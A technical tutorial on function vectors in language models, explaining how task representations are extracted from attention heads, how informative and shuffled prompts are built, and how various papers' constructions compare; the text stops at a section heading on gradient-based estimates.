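# Function vectors in language models: how to extract, test and compare task representations

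## What a function vector is

A function vector is a list of numbers, taken from inside a language model, that represents a task the model is doing, such as giving a word's opposite or naming a country's capital. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. In one experiment, they gave GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, prompts that listed pairs of opposites, and computed one vector from the model's internal activity on those prompts. They then gave it a sentence opening that didn't ask for an opposite, "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", with a test word in place of x, and added the vector partway through the computation. GPT-J produced an opposite 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it. The test words were ones whose opposites it could already give when shown examples.

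The same vector worked for every test word, so it cannot have contained the answers. The model had to produce those once the vector had supplied the task.

### The parts of the model that matter here

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The models in this literature are transformers, which turn every token into a vector, typically with a few thousand entries, and pass these vectors through a stack of layers (28 in GPT-J). Each position in the text has its own running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. The value of the residual stream after a given layer is the hidden state at that layer.

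Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head brings in information from other positions. It gives a weight to each position up to and including the current one, takes a vector from each, and adds the weighted sum to the current position's running vector. In the notation of Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, the head's contribution at position j is

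zⱼ = Σᵢ p(xᵢ) v(xᵢ)

where p(xᵢ) is the weight on position i, v(xᵢ) is the vector taken from there, and the weights sum to one. GPT-J has 16 heads in each layer, 448 in all. The other component is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a small neural network that processes each position separately. It can transform what is already at a position but cannot fetch anything from elsewhere.

Todd and colleagues write the work of one layer, at one position, as a sum:

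hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + mₗ + Σⱼ aₗⱼ

The hidden state hₗ after layer l is the sum of the hidden state after the previous layer, the output of layer l's MLP, and the outputs of all its attention heads, where aₗⱼ is the output of head j. These vectors all have the same length, so an experimenter can isolate one term, average it over many prompts, or add another vector. Adding a vector v is called injection. It changes hₗ to hₗ + v, and the later layers compute from the altered state with their weights unchanged.

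Applying the equation from the first layer upwards shows that the hidden state is the token's starting vector plus every MLP and head output so far. Todd and colleagues rely on this when they add the outputs of heads from different layers, since nearby layers write to a common space.

Most of the measurements concern the last token position. The model predicts the next token from the final hidden state there, so that state must contain the information the answer depends on. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) uses the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". The last token is the arrow, and the model continues with "Yellow". The prompt never states that the task is to name a colour, and the model's weights don't change. Doing a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning (ICL). A zero-shot prompt has no examples, and in most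 of these experiments it is just the query, such as "Corn →".

### Two papers on the same day

Hendel and colleagues proposed that ICL has two stages. The early layers compress the examples into a "task vector", and the later layers apply this vector to the query. An ordinary run of the model cannot show this, because the state at the final arrow may depend on the query as well as the examples, and the later layers can still attend to the examples directly.

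Their procedure rules out both routes. They first ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, "Plum", and saved the hidden state at the final arrow after some layer L. Then they ran the model on just the real query and an arrow, and replaced the arrow's state at layer L with the saved one. The first run did not include the real query, and the second did not include the examples, so if the model still gives the right answer, the saved vector must encode the task.

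Across seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters and 18 tasks, including finding the next letter, translating and naming a country's capital, the procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. The same models reached only 10–20% accuracy when given the query without examples. The best layer was at a similar intermediate depth in all the LLaMA models tested, whatever their size.

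In a second experiment, Hendel and colleagues gave the model examples of one task and patched in the vector for another. With "next letter" examples and a "to uppercase" vector, the model wrote the uppercase letter 77% of the time. With past-tense examples and a vector for the "-ing" form, it wrote the "-ing" form 95% of the time. These results are more telling than those of the first experiment because the vector usually determined the answer even though the prompt showed a different task. The tasks were simple, though, with answers one token long, and the experiments do not explain how the model computes the vector.

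Todd, Li and colleagues (2024) note on the project page for *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* that their preprint and Hendel's came out on the same day. The two groups worked independently, and the Todd paper later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024.

Todd and colleagues started with a cruder test. At each layer, they averaged the last token's hidden state over prompts containing examples of a task, then added that average to the hidden state at the same layer while GPT-J processed a zero-shot prompt. For antonyms, adding the layer-12 average made the model produce the correct answer on 24.3% of prompts. The effect was modest, but it was causal evidence that the later layers used what the average contained, whereas similarity among hidden states from antonym prompts would have shown only a correlation.

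They then asked which part of the hidden state was responsible. They scored each attention head by how far its usual output restored the right answer on prompts with mixed-up examples, kept the few highest-scoring heads, and summed those heads' average outputs for the task. In symbols, with A for the chosen heads and a bar for an average over prompts of task t:

vₜ = Σ āₗⱼ, summed over the heads in A

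This sum is the function vector. On zero-shot prompts for six tasks it brought GPT-J to 57.5% accuracy, against 9.5% for the layer average.

Antonyms also rule out the explanation that a function vector works by the arithmetic that word representations sometimes allow, in which adding a fixed offset to a word's vector gives the vector of a related word. Suppose an offset v led from every word to its opposite. Then big + v = small and small + v = big, so 2v = 0. That would make v zero and give "big" and "small" the same vector, but their vectors differ. No fixed offset can therefore perform a task that runs in both directions. Todd and colleagues concluded that the function vector triggers a computation in later layers. Consistent with this, adding the vector in the last few layers, where little computation remains, has almost no effect.

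### Four constructions under one name

Later papers use the term loosely. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) uses "function vectors" for both Todd's vectors and Hendel's. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) uses the term for a difference between two averages, and *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) uses it for an average taken at the very end of the model. Of these four quantities, only Todd's sum of head outputs is a function vector (FV) in the original sense, and descriptive names distinguish the other three.

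| Construction | What it averages, at the last token | Over which prompts | At which layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector (FV) | The outputs of a few selected attention heads, averaged head by head and then summed | Prompts with examples of the task; Todd and colleagues used 100, each with ten examples | No single layer; GPT-J's ten heads lie mostly in the early-middle layers |
| Layer-average vector | The whole hidden state | Prompts with examples of the task | One layer, such as layer 12 in GPT-J |
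| Mean-difference vector | The whole hidden state with examples, minus the whole hidden state without them | In Nadaf, 15 inputs with correct examples and 15 zero-shot prompts | One layer, found by trying them all |
| Category vector | The whole hidden state | In Eidt and Feldhus, five prompts from one semantic category, without worked examples | The last layer |

The layer average includes far more than the FV. GPT-J's hidden state at layer 12 is the sum of the final token's starting vector, about a dozen MLP outputs and roughly two hundred head outputs. Averaging over prompts weakens what is specific to one query but keeps what the prompts share, which includes the layout and the final token as well as the task. The FV keeps only ten head outputs and no MLP outputs. It also doesn't belong to a particular layer, so the experimenter has to choose where to inject it. Todd and colleagues usually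 injected it about a third of the way up the model.

Hendel's task vector resembles the layer average, since both are whole hidden states at the last token. But the task vector comes from a single prompt with a dummy query and replaces the existing state, whereas the layer average is added to it. The term "task vector" is also used more loosely. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes task vectors as typically an average of the residual stream at the arrow tokens over many prompts, so it uses Hendel's term for a layer average.

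The mean-difference vector is a layer average over one set of prompts minus the average over a second set. The subtraction removes whatever the two sets share, such as the starting vector of a final token common to both, so what remains depends on the second set. Nadaf subtracts the average over zero-shot prompts that name the task, as in "The opposite of {X} is", from the average over prompts that both name and demonstrate it. The vector therefore captures what the demonstrations add. Nadaf also multiplies the vector by a factor before injection, starting from eight values between 0.5 and 5, and reports the best accuracy over all factors and layers, while Todd and colleagues add the FV without scaling it.

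The category vector differs most from the original. Eidt and Feldhus built it for ELIA, a web tool that explains model internals to non-specialists, and they compare new prompts with it instead of injecting it. Their prompts are plain questions and sentence openings, such as "What city serves as the capital of Japan?" and "The capital of France is", so no in-context learning is involved. The vector is also an average of last-layer states, which the model converts directly into next-token probabilities. It may therefore reflect the words the model is about to produce as much as the task, and the two example prompts call for quite different next words because one stops at "is" and the other ends with a question mark.

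Even among vectors built from attention heads the recipe varies:

- Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, select heads much as Todd did but sum their outputs on one prompt, without averaging over prompts, because they want to see how individual examples contribute.
- Adler and colleagues predict each head's output from its average attention behaviour, and build the vector from the amount by which the real output departs from that prediction. Choosing heads by the size of this departure gave accuracy comparable to Todd's method of selection.
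- Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, leave the sum alone and change only the test for choosing heads, picking those whose outputs group by concept across different prompt formats. In four models, the top 20 heads under this test and the top 20 under Todd's had at most four in common. The resulting vectors steered the model less strongly when the formats matched and more consistently when they did not.
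- *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) includes among its baselines a "state vector", which collects attention activations at the separator tokens of every example in the prompt.

Findings about one way of constructing a task vector don't always hold for another. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) tested FVs against in-context vectors, which are derived from contrasts between whole-model activations and so are closer to the mean difference than to the FV. On Llama 2-Chat with seven billion parameters, FVs performed better on every task with a precise answer (antonyms, synonyms, capitalisation and capital cities). In-context vectors performed better on the two tasks that require a broad change in style, detoxifying a sentence and turning a negative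 sentiment positive. On the sentiment task, the FV shifted the model's output in the wrong direction. The methods also differ in where they add the vector, with FVs added at one layer and in-context vectors at all layers, so the results compare the methods as a whole and don't isolate the effect of the vectors.

Yanaka and Yamamoto compared FVs with Hendel-style task vectors on GPT-J and Qwen3-4B. Both worked well for picking out the negating word in a sentence, FVs in the middle layers and task vectors in the late ones. Both did worse at finding the stretch of the sentence that the negation affects, where task vectors outperformed FVs. One reason they suggest for these differences is that an FV is added to the model's activation, which preserves what the model has already computed at that position, while a task vector replaces it. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible.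 If it is right, part of the difference between "function vectors" and "task vectors" in the literature comes from how the vectors are applied.

Results sometimes carry over from one construction to another. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, studied when task representations form as a model works through a prompt. They relied mainly on Hendel's method and report that function vectors gave consistent results. They had to check this, however, and many papers use only one construction.

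### Task vectors made of weights

"Task vector" has an older meaning that has nothing to do with activations. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, take a pre-trained model, train it further on a task, and subtract the old weights from the new:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(pre-trained)

The result has one entry for every parameter of the model, so for GPT-J it would have six billion numbers, compared with the few thousand in a hidden state. Making a task vector requires training, whereas an FV requires only running the model on prompts. Adding τ, scaled by a factor λ, to a model's weights changes the model's behavior on every later prompt, while an injected activation vector affects only the run it is added to. Task vectors can also be subtracted. Ilharco and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, subtracted the resulting task vector from the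 original model, and cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

Hendel and colleagues knew of this usage and chose the same term because they thought the two kinds of vector had a similar motivation.

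## Writing prompts that show the task and prompts that hide it

Extracting a function vector takes two sets of prompts for each task. The informative prompts demonstrate the task with worked examples, and experimenters average the model's activations on them to build the vector. The uninformative prompts look the same but don't demonstrate the task. Experimenters score each attention head by inserting its average output from the informative prompts into runs on the uninformative ones.

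Todd and colleagues used 100 informative prompts per task for the averages and 25 uninformative ones for the head scores, all with ten examples. Their default layout puts "Q:" and the input on one line, "A:" and the answer on the next, and a blank line between examples. The prompt ends with a new input, the query, and a bare "A:". To make an uninformative prompt, they keep the inputs and shuffle the answers. For the task of putting a verb into the past tense, a prompt and its shuffled twin could look like this:

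| After "Q:" | After "A:", informative prompt | After "A:", shuffled prompt |
|---|---|---|
| swim | swam | took |
| buy | bought | sang |
| make | made | ran |
| sing | sang | gave |
| write | wrote | bought |
| take | took | went |
| go | went | made |
| teach | taught | swam |
| run | ran | taught |
| give | gave | wrote |
| drive | (the model answers) | (the model answers) |

The right answer is "drove" in both cases. The two prompts have the same words and layout and differ only in which answer follows which verb, so any difference in a head's output between them can't come from the vocabulary or the layout.

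### Keeping only the successful prompts

An informative prompt is included in the average only if the model ranks the right answer first. Otherwise the examples may have failed to convey the task, and the head outputs on that prompt would dilute the average. Todd and colleagues also filter tasks and test queries. They use a task to score heads only if the model, given ten examples, does better than it would by always giving the most common answer. This left 18 tasks for GPT-J. In their main results, they test only on queries the model already answers correctly when given ten examples.

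Because of these filters, the FV's 57.5% accuracy on zero-shot prompts covers only queries that GPT-J could already answer from examples. If a model could answer 80% of all queries that way, the same result might amount to only 46% of the full set. The difference seems small in practice. When Todd and colleagues dropped the filter on test queries, accuracy fell slightly on a few tasks and hardly changed on the others.

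However, that check kept the filter on the extraction prompts, so the results can't show whether a model forms a usable representation of a task on prompts it gets wrong. The model may have failed to infer the task, or it may have inferred that the answer should be a capital city without knowing that particular capital.

### What a shuffled prompt still reveals

Shuffling the answers hides only part of the task. In the table above, every answer in the shuffled prompt is still a past-tense verb, which is a strong hint about what should follow "drive". Across the six main tasks of Todd and colleagues, GPT-J answered 39.1% of shuffled prompts correctly, against 5.5% when it saw only the query. For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the figures were 52.3% and 8.2%.

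This effect was known before function vectors. Min, Lyu and colleagues reported in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) that replacing the answers in the examples with random ones barely hurt performance on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. Much of the examples' benefit came from what they still showed the model: which answers were possible, what kind of text to expect and how to format a reply.

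Head-selection scores therefore measure what a head adds to a prompt that already reveals part of the task. A head whose output conveys only "answer with a past-tense verb" can add little to a prompt that contains ten past-tense verbs. It may get a low score even if the model relies on it in ordinary prompts, so the choice of uninformative prompt partly determines which heads are included in the vector.

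### Instructions instead of examples

If a function vector represents a task independently of how the prompt conveys it, an instruction and a set of examples should produce much the same vector. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested this on 50 datasets from Todd's collection. They left out six classification datasets because the instructions for them often didn't specify the form of the answer, whereas examples show it.

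They had Llama-3.1-405B read examples of each task and write about 200 short instructions for it, plus a set of longer ones. The instructions for antonyms included "Create an opposing term" and "Reverse the semantic meaning". For each model and task, they kept the five instructions with the highest accuracy. They then computed the averages from 100 successful prompts, 20 for each instruction, and the head scores from 25 uninformative prompts, five for each instruction.

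An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so the uninformative prompts needed a different design. Davidson and colleagues replaced the instruction with text of about the same length and about the same probability under the model, and tried three sources for it:

| Source of the replacement text | What it does | Replacement for "Create an opposing term" |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled tokens | Matches the instruction token by token in probability, usually producing nonsense | "Success bearings line example" |
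| Real text | Takes the opening words of a passage from Wikipedia | "In normal gas exchange" |
| Another task's instruction | Names a task, but the wrong one | "Provide the plural version" |

A replacement instruction from another task still indicates that there is a task to do, whereas nonsense and encyclopedia text do not. A head that responds to instructions in general could therefore score well against nonsense and poorly against the wrong instruction. In practice, the top heads varied little across the replacements, and the final scores average over all three sources and both instruction lengths.

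Without any instruction, the models answered fewer than 20% of the queries correctly. Adding the extracted instruction vector raised this to over 50% in the best models. The actual instructions did considerably better, at 71–85% in the study's four main models (Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, each in a base version and a version trained further to follow instructions). The vector worked less well in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, partly because the fixed injection layer, a third of the way up, was a poor choice for that model.

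Instructions and examples mostly picked out different heads. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had 7 in common in both Llama-3.2-3B models and 4 in both Llama-3.1-8B models. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average in models of this size, so the overlap is real, but most of each vector comes from heads that don't contribute to the other. Among the top 20 heads, the average score for examples was two to five times the average for instructions, which suggests that instructions are processed by more heads. The cut-off at 20 is more arbitrary when many heads have similar small scores, so the exact number of shared heads deserves some caution.

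Davidson and colleagues also built vectors from the heads chosen with instructions and the average outputs of those heads on examples, and then did the reverse. Both mixtures did worse than the ordinary vectors, but in most comparisons, combining instruction heads with example outputs reduced accuracy less than the reverse. The researchers conclude that the model infers tasks from instructions partly through heads that play a minor role when it learns from examples.

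#### Do the two vectors carry different information?

When Davidson and colleagues added both vectors at the same layer, accuracy was higher than with either one alone in every main model except the base Llama-3.1-8B. They take this as evidence that the vectors carry complementary information. But adding two vectors is also a larger intervention than adding one, so as a control they added the same vector twice. In some models and tests, this worked about as well as adding both, and occasionally better.

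Some of the gain from combining the vectors comes from the larger size of the added vector, so the gain is weak evidence that the two differ in content. They may still differ, because doubling one vector matched the combination less often when the test prompts differed in kind from those used for extraction, and also when the experimenters chose the best injection layer for each model. A comparison that kept the total length of the added vector fixed would better separate the effect of content from the effect of size.

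More of the evidence that the representations differ comes from the heads and from how the vectors transfer. Instruction vectors worked well on bare queries but poorly on prompts with shuffled examples, where example-based vectors did well. However, this comparison is biased toward the example-based vectors, because they come from heads selected for their effect on prompts with shuffled examples.

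Further training also affects the two kinds of vector differently. In the OLMo 2 family, whose developers released the model after each stage of training, example-based vectors worked at every stage. Instruction vectors improved after the model trained on sample responses and again after it trained on people's preferences between responses. The final stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference.

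Davidson and colleagues found no common representation with this method, but note that they can't prove none exists. They used simple tasks, models of up to eight billion parameters, one prompt layout and one random seed per setting.

### How the examples in a prompt combine

Wang and colleagues, who compute a separate vector v for each prompt, used masking to find out what each example contributes to it. For each example i, they blocked the last token from attending to anything except that example and the query, and recorded the resulting vector vᵢ. They then tested how closely a weighted sum of these vectors matches v:

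v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

They fitted one set of weights to a batch of prompts, so each weight belongs to a position in the prompt and stays the same whatever example appears there. In their main model, Gemma-2 2B, the mean cosine similarity between the fitted and actual vectors was at least 0.925 (1 means the same direction). The mean R², the share of the variation that the fit accounts for, was at least 0.875.

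This fit could have failed even though attention is a weighted sum, because the attention weights depend on the whole prompt, and masking out the other examples can change them in ways that no fixed set of weights would capture. As a control, Wang and colleagues swapped in example vectors from other prompts for the same task, and the cosine was still often 0.80–0.85 and R² 0.70–0.80. So a large part of the match reflects what all prompts for a task have in common, and the specific examples account for the improvement over this control.

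In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues report that injecting the fitted vector recovers at least 97% of the accuracy of the prompt's actual vector. The match was looser in a small check on prompts with 20 examples, where R² ranged from 0.69 to 0.90 and the fitted vector reached 82% to 112% of the actual vector's accuracy.

#### Ambiguous examples

Some examples make the task clearer than others. "Buy → bought" shows that the task is to form the past tense, but "let → let" fits both that task and copying the word. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues found that Gemma-2 2B still answered 95% of queries correctly when seven out of ten examples were ambiguous. When they blocked the flow of information between examples, accuracy dropped to 56%, and most of the errors were copies of the input.

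Wang and colleagues used the same kind of mask to find out why. It stops the examples from attending to one another but, unlike the mask that isolates one example, lets the last token attend to the whole prompt. Their prompts had about two ambiguous examples for every unambiguous one, and they varied the order of the examples so that a bias toward recent ones would not distort the result.

Even under the mask, the heads gave more attention to the unambiguous examples. On ten-example past-tense prompts, the three unambiguous examples received 32% of the attention with the mask and 61% without it. In five-example prompts with unambiguous examples in second and fourth place, removing the mask raised the fitted weights of those two from 0.21 and 0.32 to 0.39 and 0.50. The last example's weight, the largest under the mask, fell from 0.35 to about zero. On tasks without ambiguous examples, removing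 the mask mostly made attention more even, by weakening the bias toward recent examples.

#### The two-by-two test

An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position it can attend to. This query vector is different from the query at the end of the prompt. The head then uses the weights to combine the value vectors from those positions. Letting the examples exchange information could therefore help by changing the queries and keys, which determine how much attention each example gets, or by changing the values, which determine what the head takes from each example.

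To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues recorded queries, keys and values in runs with and without the mask, and combined them in all four ways. F is the accuracy that the resulting vector achieves when injected into zero-shot prompts:

| | Values from the masked run | Values from the normal run |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys from the masked run | F(0,0) | F(0,1) |
| Queries and keys from the normal run | F(1,0) | F(1,1) |

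The contribution of queries and keys is the average gain from switching them to the normal run, over both settings of the values:

φ(QK) = ½[F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½[F(1,1) − F(0,1)]

The same calculation with the roles swapped gives the contribution of the values, φ(V). The two contributions add up to the total gain, F(1,1) − F(0,0).

Wang and colleagues ran this test on 180 combinations of six models, five ambiguous tasks, three prompt lengths and two arrangements of the examples. Queries and keys contributed at least five percentage points in 146 of them. Values contributed that much in 56, and queries and keys also did in all but 3 of those. In 48 of 90 combinations with ordinary tasks, neither contribution reached five points. Communication between examples therefore matters most when some of them are ambiguous, and it helps mainly by directing attention to the informative ones.

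They also tested whether the examples or the final query produce this shift in attention. They replaced one or the other in a prompt, computed the last token's query vector from that prompt, and put the vector into the normal run. On most ambiguous tasks, replacing the examples did more damage. Capitalisation was the exception, because its final query carried much of the information needed to choose between examples.

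All of these tasks have short, definite answers. Each accuracy is also the best found over a range of injection layers and scaling factors, with factors as high as 30 in some models. The accuracies are therefore not comparable with Todd's, which come from a fixed layer and an unscaled vector.

### Practical choices

**Number of examples.** Ten examples is a reasonable default, since GPT-J's accuracy levels off after a few examples on many of Todd and colleagues' tasks. Li and colleagues varied the number from 0 to 32 in Gemma 3 models and found that more examples gave better task vectors on 12 of 14 simple tasks. The exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. On these two tasks, the models themselves improved with more examples, but a vector from a 32-example prompt recovered less than half of that accuracy. Adding examples to the extraction prompts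 probably won't fix a vector that performs badly on tasks like these.

**Ambiguity.** To extract a clean vector, it is best to remove examples that fit more than one task. The heads may give these examples little weight, which would leave the prompt with fewer useful examples than it appears to have. Todd and colleagues removed translation pairs in which the English and target words are the same, and kept only one answer where a word had several valid antonyms or translations. A study of how models choose between examples instead needs a known proportion of ambiguous examples in varied positions.

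**Delimiters.** The characters that separate examples in a prompt can greatly change accuracy. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 punctuation marks and other symbols between the examples in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The gap between the best and worst choice was 18 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. Llama's 70-billion-parameter version was no more robust. Line breaks and exclamation marks worked well overall, and naming the delimiter in the prompt also helped. Su and colleagues did not extract function vectors, but a poor delimiter would leave fewer successful prompts to average over when extracting one.

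The token just before the answer matters too, because experimenters usually read the vector there. Li and colleagues found that task vectors that work on new prompts form mainly at the colon after "A", and that most other formatting tokens, such as the "Q" and the line break, don't produce them reliably. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) suggests that pre-trained models summarise the task at the token between input and answer because they have learned what that token means. In small transformers trained from scratch, where such a token has no prior meaning, task vectors emerged only when no token separated the input from the answer.

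An extracted vector works fairly well on other layouts, though less predictably. Across 20 different templates, Todd and colleagues' vectors gave GPT-J an average zero-shot accuracy of 40.0%, compared with 57.5% on the original template, and the standard deviation rose from 1.7 to 16.7 points. Testing a vector on several layouts is therefore worthwhile before drawing conclusions from a low score.

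One-token answers are the simplest to score. Todd and colleagues restricted their antonyms and synonyms to words of one token each, and in other tasks they scored only the first token of longer answers. Scoring only the first token can credit a wrong answer when several answers start alike, as the capitals San José and San Salvador do. Li and colleagues required the whole answer to match, which avoids that problem but marks valid alternatives wrong, such as a different correct antonym. They also found that a single vector could support an answer several words long, but its influence faded when the answer consisted of independent parts, such as the antonyms of three words. For such tasks, scoring each part separately shows where the vector stops working.

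## Finding the attention heads and building the vector

Once the two sets of prompts are ready, the experimenter identifies which attention heads carry information about the task. Todd and colleagues do this with causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. The cause is the set of worked examples, the effect is a higher probability of the right answer, and the intermediate step is a single head's output at the last token. They test heads rather than MLPs because only heads can move information from the examples to the last token.

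### Scoring a head

For each task, they first run the model on the informative prompts and average every head's output at the last token. For head j in layer l, the average is

āₗⱼ = (1/N) Σ aₗⱼ(p)

where the sum runs over the N informative prompts p.

They then run the model on a shuffled prompt, p̃, and record f(p̃)[y], the probability of the right answer y. They run the same prompt a second time, but overwrite the head's last-token output with its average āₗⱼ. They leave the rest of the prompt and the model alone, and the later layers compute from the altered state. The change in probability is the head's causal indirect effect (CIE) on that prompt:

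CIE(aₗⱼ | p̃) = f(p̃ | aₗⱼ := āₗⱼ)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

The effect is "indirect" because the informative examples can influence this run only through the one head. The effect includes everything that follows from the change, such as a later head attending differently. *HydraHead* (2026), a paper on combining different kinds of attention in one model, uses a narrower measure for some of its heads, freezing the outputs of all later attention layers so that a head can affect the answer only through the residual stream and the later MLPs.

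One prompt is a noisy basis for a score, so Todd and colleagues average the CIE over the shuffled prompts for each task, and then over tasks. The result is the head's average indirect effect (AIE):

AIE(aₗⱼ) = (1/T) Σ (1/M) Σ CIE(aₗⱼ | p̃)

The inner sum runs over the M shuffled prompts for a task, and the outer sum runs over the T tasks. For GPT-J, M is 25 and T is 18.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a model has only three heads and the experimenter scores them on one task with two shuffled prompts. The table gives invented probabilities of the right answer in each run.

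| | No change | Head 1 overwritten | Head 2 overwritten | Head 3 overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

On prompt 1 the three effects are 0.24, 0.02 and −0.01. The negative value means head 3's usual output made the right answer slightly less likely. On prompt 2 the effects are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.01, so averaging over the two prompts gives AIEs of 0.17, 0.04 and 0.

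When the right answer already has a high probability, as on prompt 2, a head can't raise it as much. This starting probability varies widely between tasks. In Gemma-2 2B, Adler and colleagues found that it averaged 0.04 on shuffled prompts for translation into French and 0.35 for antonyms. They report that the AIE ranking is noisier on tasks that are easier to guess.

### Summing the outputs

The function vector is the sum of the average outputs āₗⱼ of the heads with the highest AIE. In the invented example, if the experimenter keeps heads 1 and 2 and their average outputs are (3, 1) and (1, −2), the function vector is (4, −1).

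The AIE determines only which heads enter the sum. Head 1 scored about four times as high as head 2, but their outputs have equal weight in the sum. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (2025) criticizes this equal weighting and instead learns a weight for each head, with a separate weighted sum for every layer. This may fit the task better, but it adds a training step, and the resulting vector reflects that training as well as the heads' normal outputs.

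A head first computes a vector that is shorter than the hidden state. In the standard description of a transformer, each layer joins the short vectors of all its heads end to end and multiplies the result by one large output matrix. Todd and colleagues use an equivalent description, which cuts that matrix into one block W per head:

aₗⱼ = headₗⱼ Wₗⱼ

Multiplying the short vector by the block expands it to full length, so the experimenter can add it to the outputs of other heads. The experimenter usually adds the sum to the residual stream at a single layer, but can instead add each head's output back at its own layer.

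The number of heads to keep is a matter of judgement. On most of the 18 tasks, GPT-J's accuracy began to level off at about ten heads, though some tasks kept improving with more. Each extra head changes the vector's magnitude as well as its content, so some of the improvement may come from greater magnitude alone. For bigger models, Todd and colleagues increased the number of heads they kept roughly in proportion to the model's total.

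The table below lists their choices. The last column gives the compute needed to score every head on 25 shuffled prompts, which takes one patched run per head per prompt.

| Model | Layers × heads per layer | Heads in total | Heads kept | Patched runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 28 × 16 | 448 | 10 | 11,200 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 20 | 25,600 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 × 40 | 1,600 | 50 | 40,000 |
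| GPT-NeoX | 44 × 64 | 2,816 | 50 | 70,400 |
| Llama 2 70B | 80 × 64 | 5,120 | 100 | 128,000 |

Patching takes 201,600 runs across GPT-J's 18 tasks, or 11,200 per task. Each task needs only 100 runs for the averages and 25 for the unpatched baselines. Each run also takes more compute in a larger model, so the total compute grows quickly with model size.

### Where the heads are and what they attend to

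In the models that Opiełka and colleagues tested, most heads have an AIE near zero and a few have higher values. Even the highest AIE in GPT-J is only about 0.053, so the strongest head raises the probability of the right answer by about five percentage points on average. The maximum is about 0.047 in Llama 2 7B and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B. A function vector therefore depends on the combined effect of several heads, and in larger models that effect seems to be spread across more of them.

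The top heads are mostly in the middle of the network. Nine of GPT-J's ten are in layers 8 to 15 and the tenth is in layer 24, counting the first layer as 0. In GPT-NeoX they are somewhat earlier relative to the network's depth, between layers 10 and 20 of 44.

From the last token, these heads attend most strongly to the answers in the examples. With "swim → swam", for instance, they would take most of their information from the position of "swam". That position can hold more than the word itself, because earlier heads may already have moved information about "swim" to it. Without that information, a head probably couldn't distinguish the past-tense task from a task of copying past-tense verbs.

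The pattern resembles that of induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Researchers usually identify induction heads by running the model on repeated sequences of random tokens. When Todd and colleagues ran this test on GPT-J, three of their ten heads scored fairly high, placing 31–56% of their attention on the token an induction head would attend to. Other heads in the set attended to the answers in prompts with worked examples but did not show the induction pattern on random tokens.

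Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They averaged each head's effect over 37 tasks and took the top 2% of heads for each type. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The function-vector heads were also slightly deeper in the network.

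The two types of head are still related. In most of the models, the function-vector heads scored higher on the induction test than about 90–95% of all heads. Yin and Steinhardt followed heads through training and found that many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, while no heads changed from function-vector to induction. They speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the more abstract function-vector mechanism.

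### One set of heads for all tasks, or one for each

Todd and colleagues average over tasks before they rank the heads, so every task in GPT-J uses the same ten heads, and only their average outputs differ between tasks. Building a vector for a new task therefore takes only 100 ordinary runs on informative prompts, with no patched runs.

With a shared set of heads, an experimenter can also choose the heads on some tasks and test them on others. In their later experiments, Yin and Steinhardt scored heads on 26 tasks and measured performance on 19 others. Without this split, heads could look important only because the experimenter chose them for their effect on the test tasks.

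For simple tasks in GPT-J, averaging over tasks has little effect on which heads are chosen, because the heads with large effects are much the same from task to task. Adler and colleagues repeated the AIE procedure separately for antonyms, capitals and the past tense, and recovered seven, eight and seven of the ten shared heads, respectively.

But averaging across tasks can hide a specialised head. If a head raises the probability of the right answer by 0.18 on one of 18 tasks and has no effect on the rest, its AIE is only 0.01. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) avoids this by ranking the heads separately for each relation between objects in an image and using the top ten. That requires a full round of patched runs for every relation. It also makes the vectors harder to compare, since two vectors may differ partly because they come from different heads.

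### Estimating the effects from gradients

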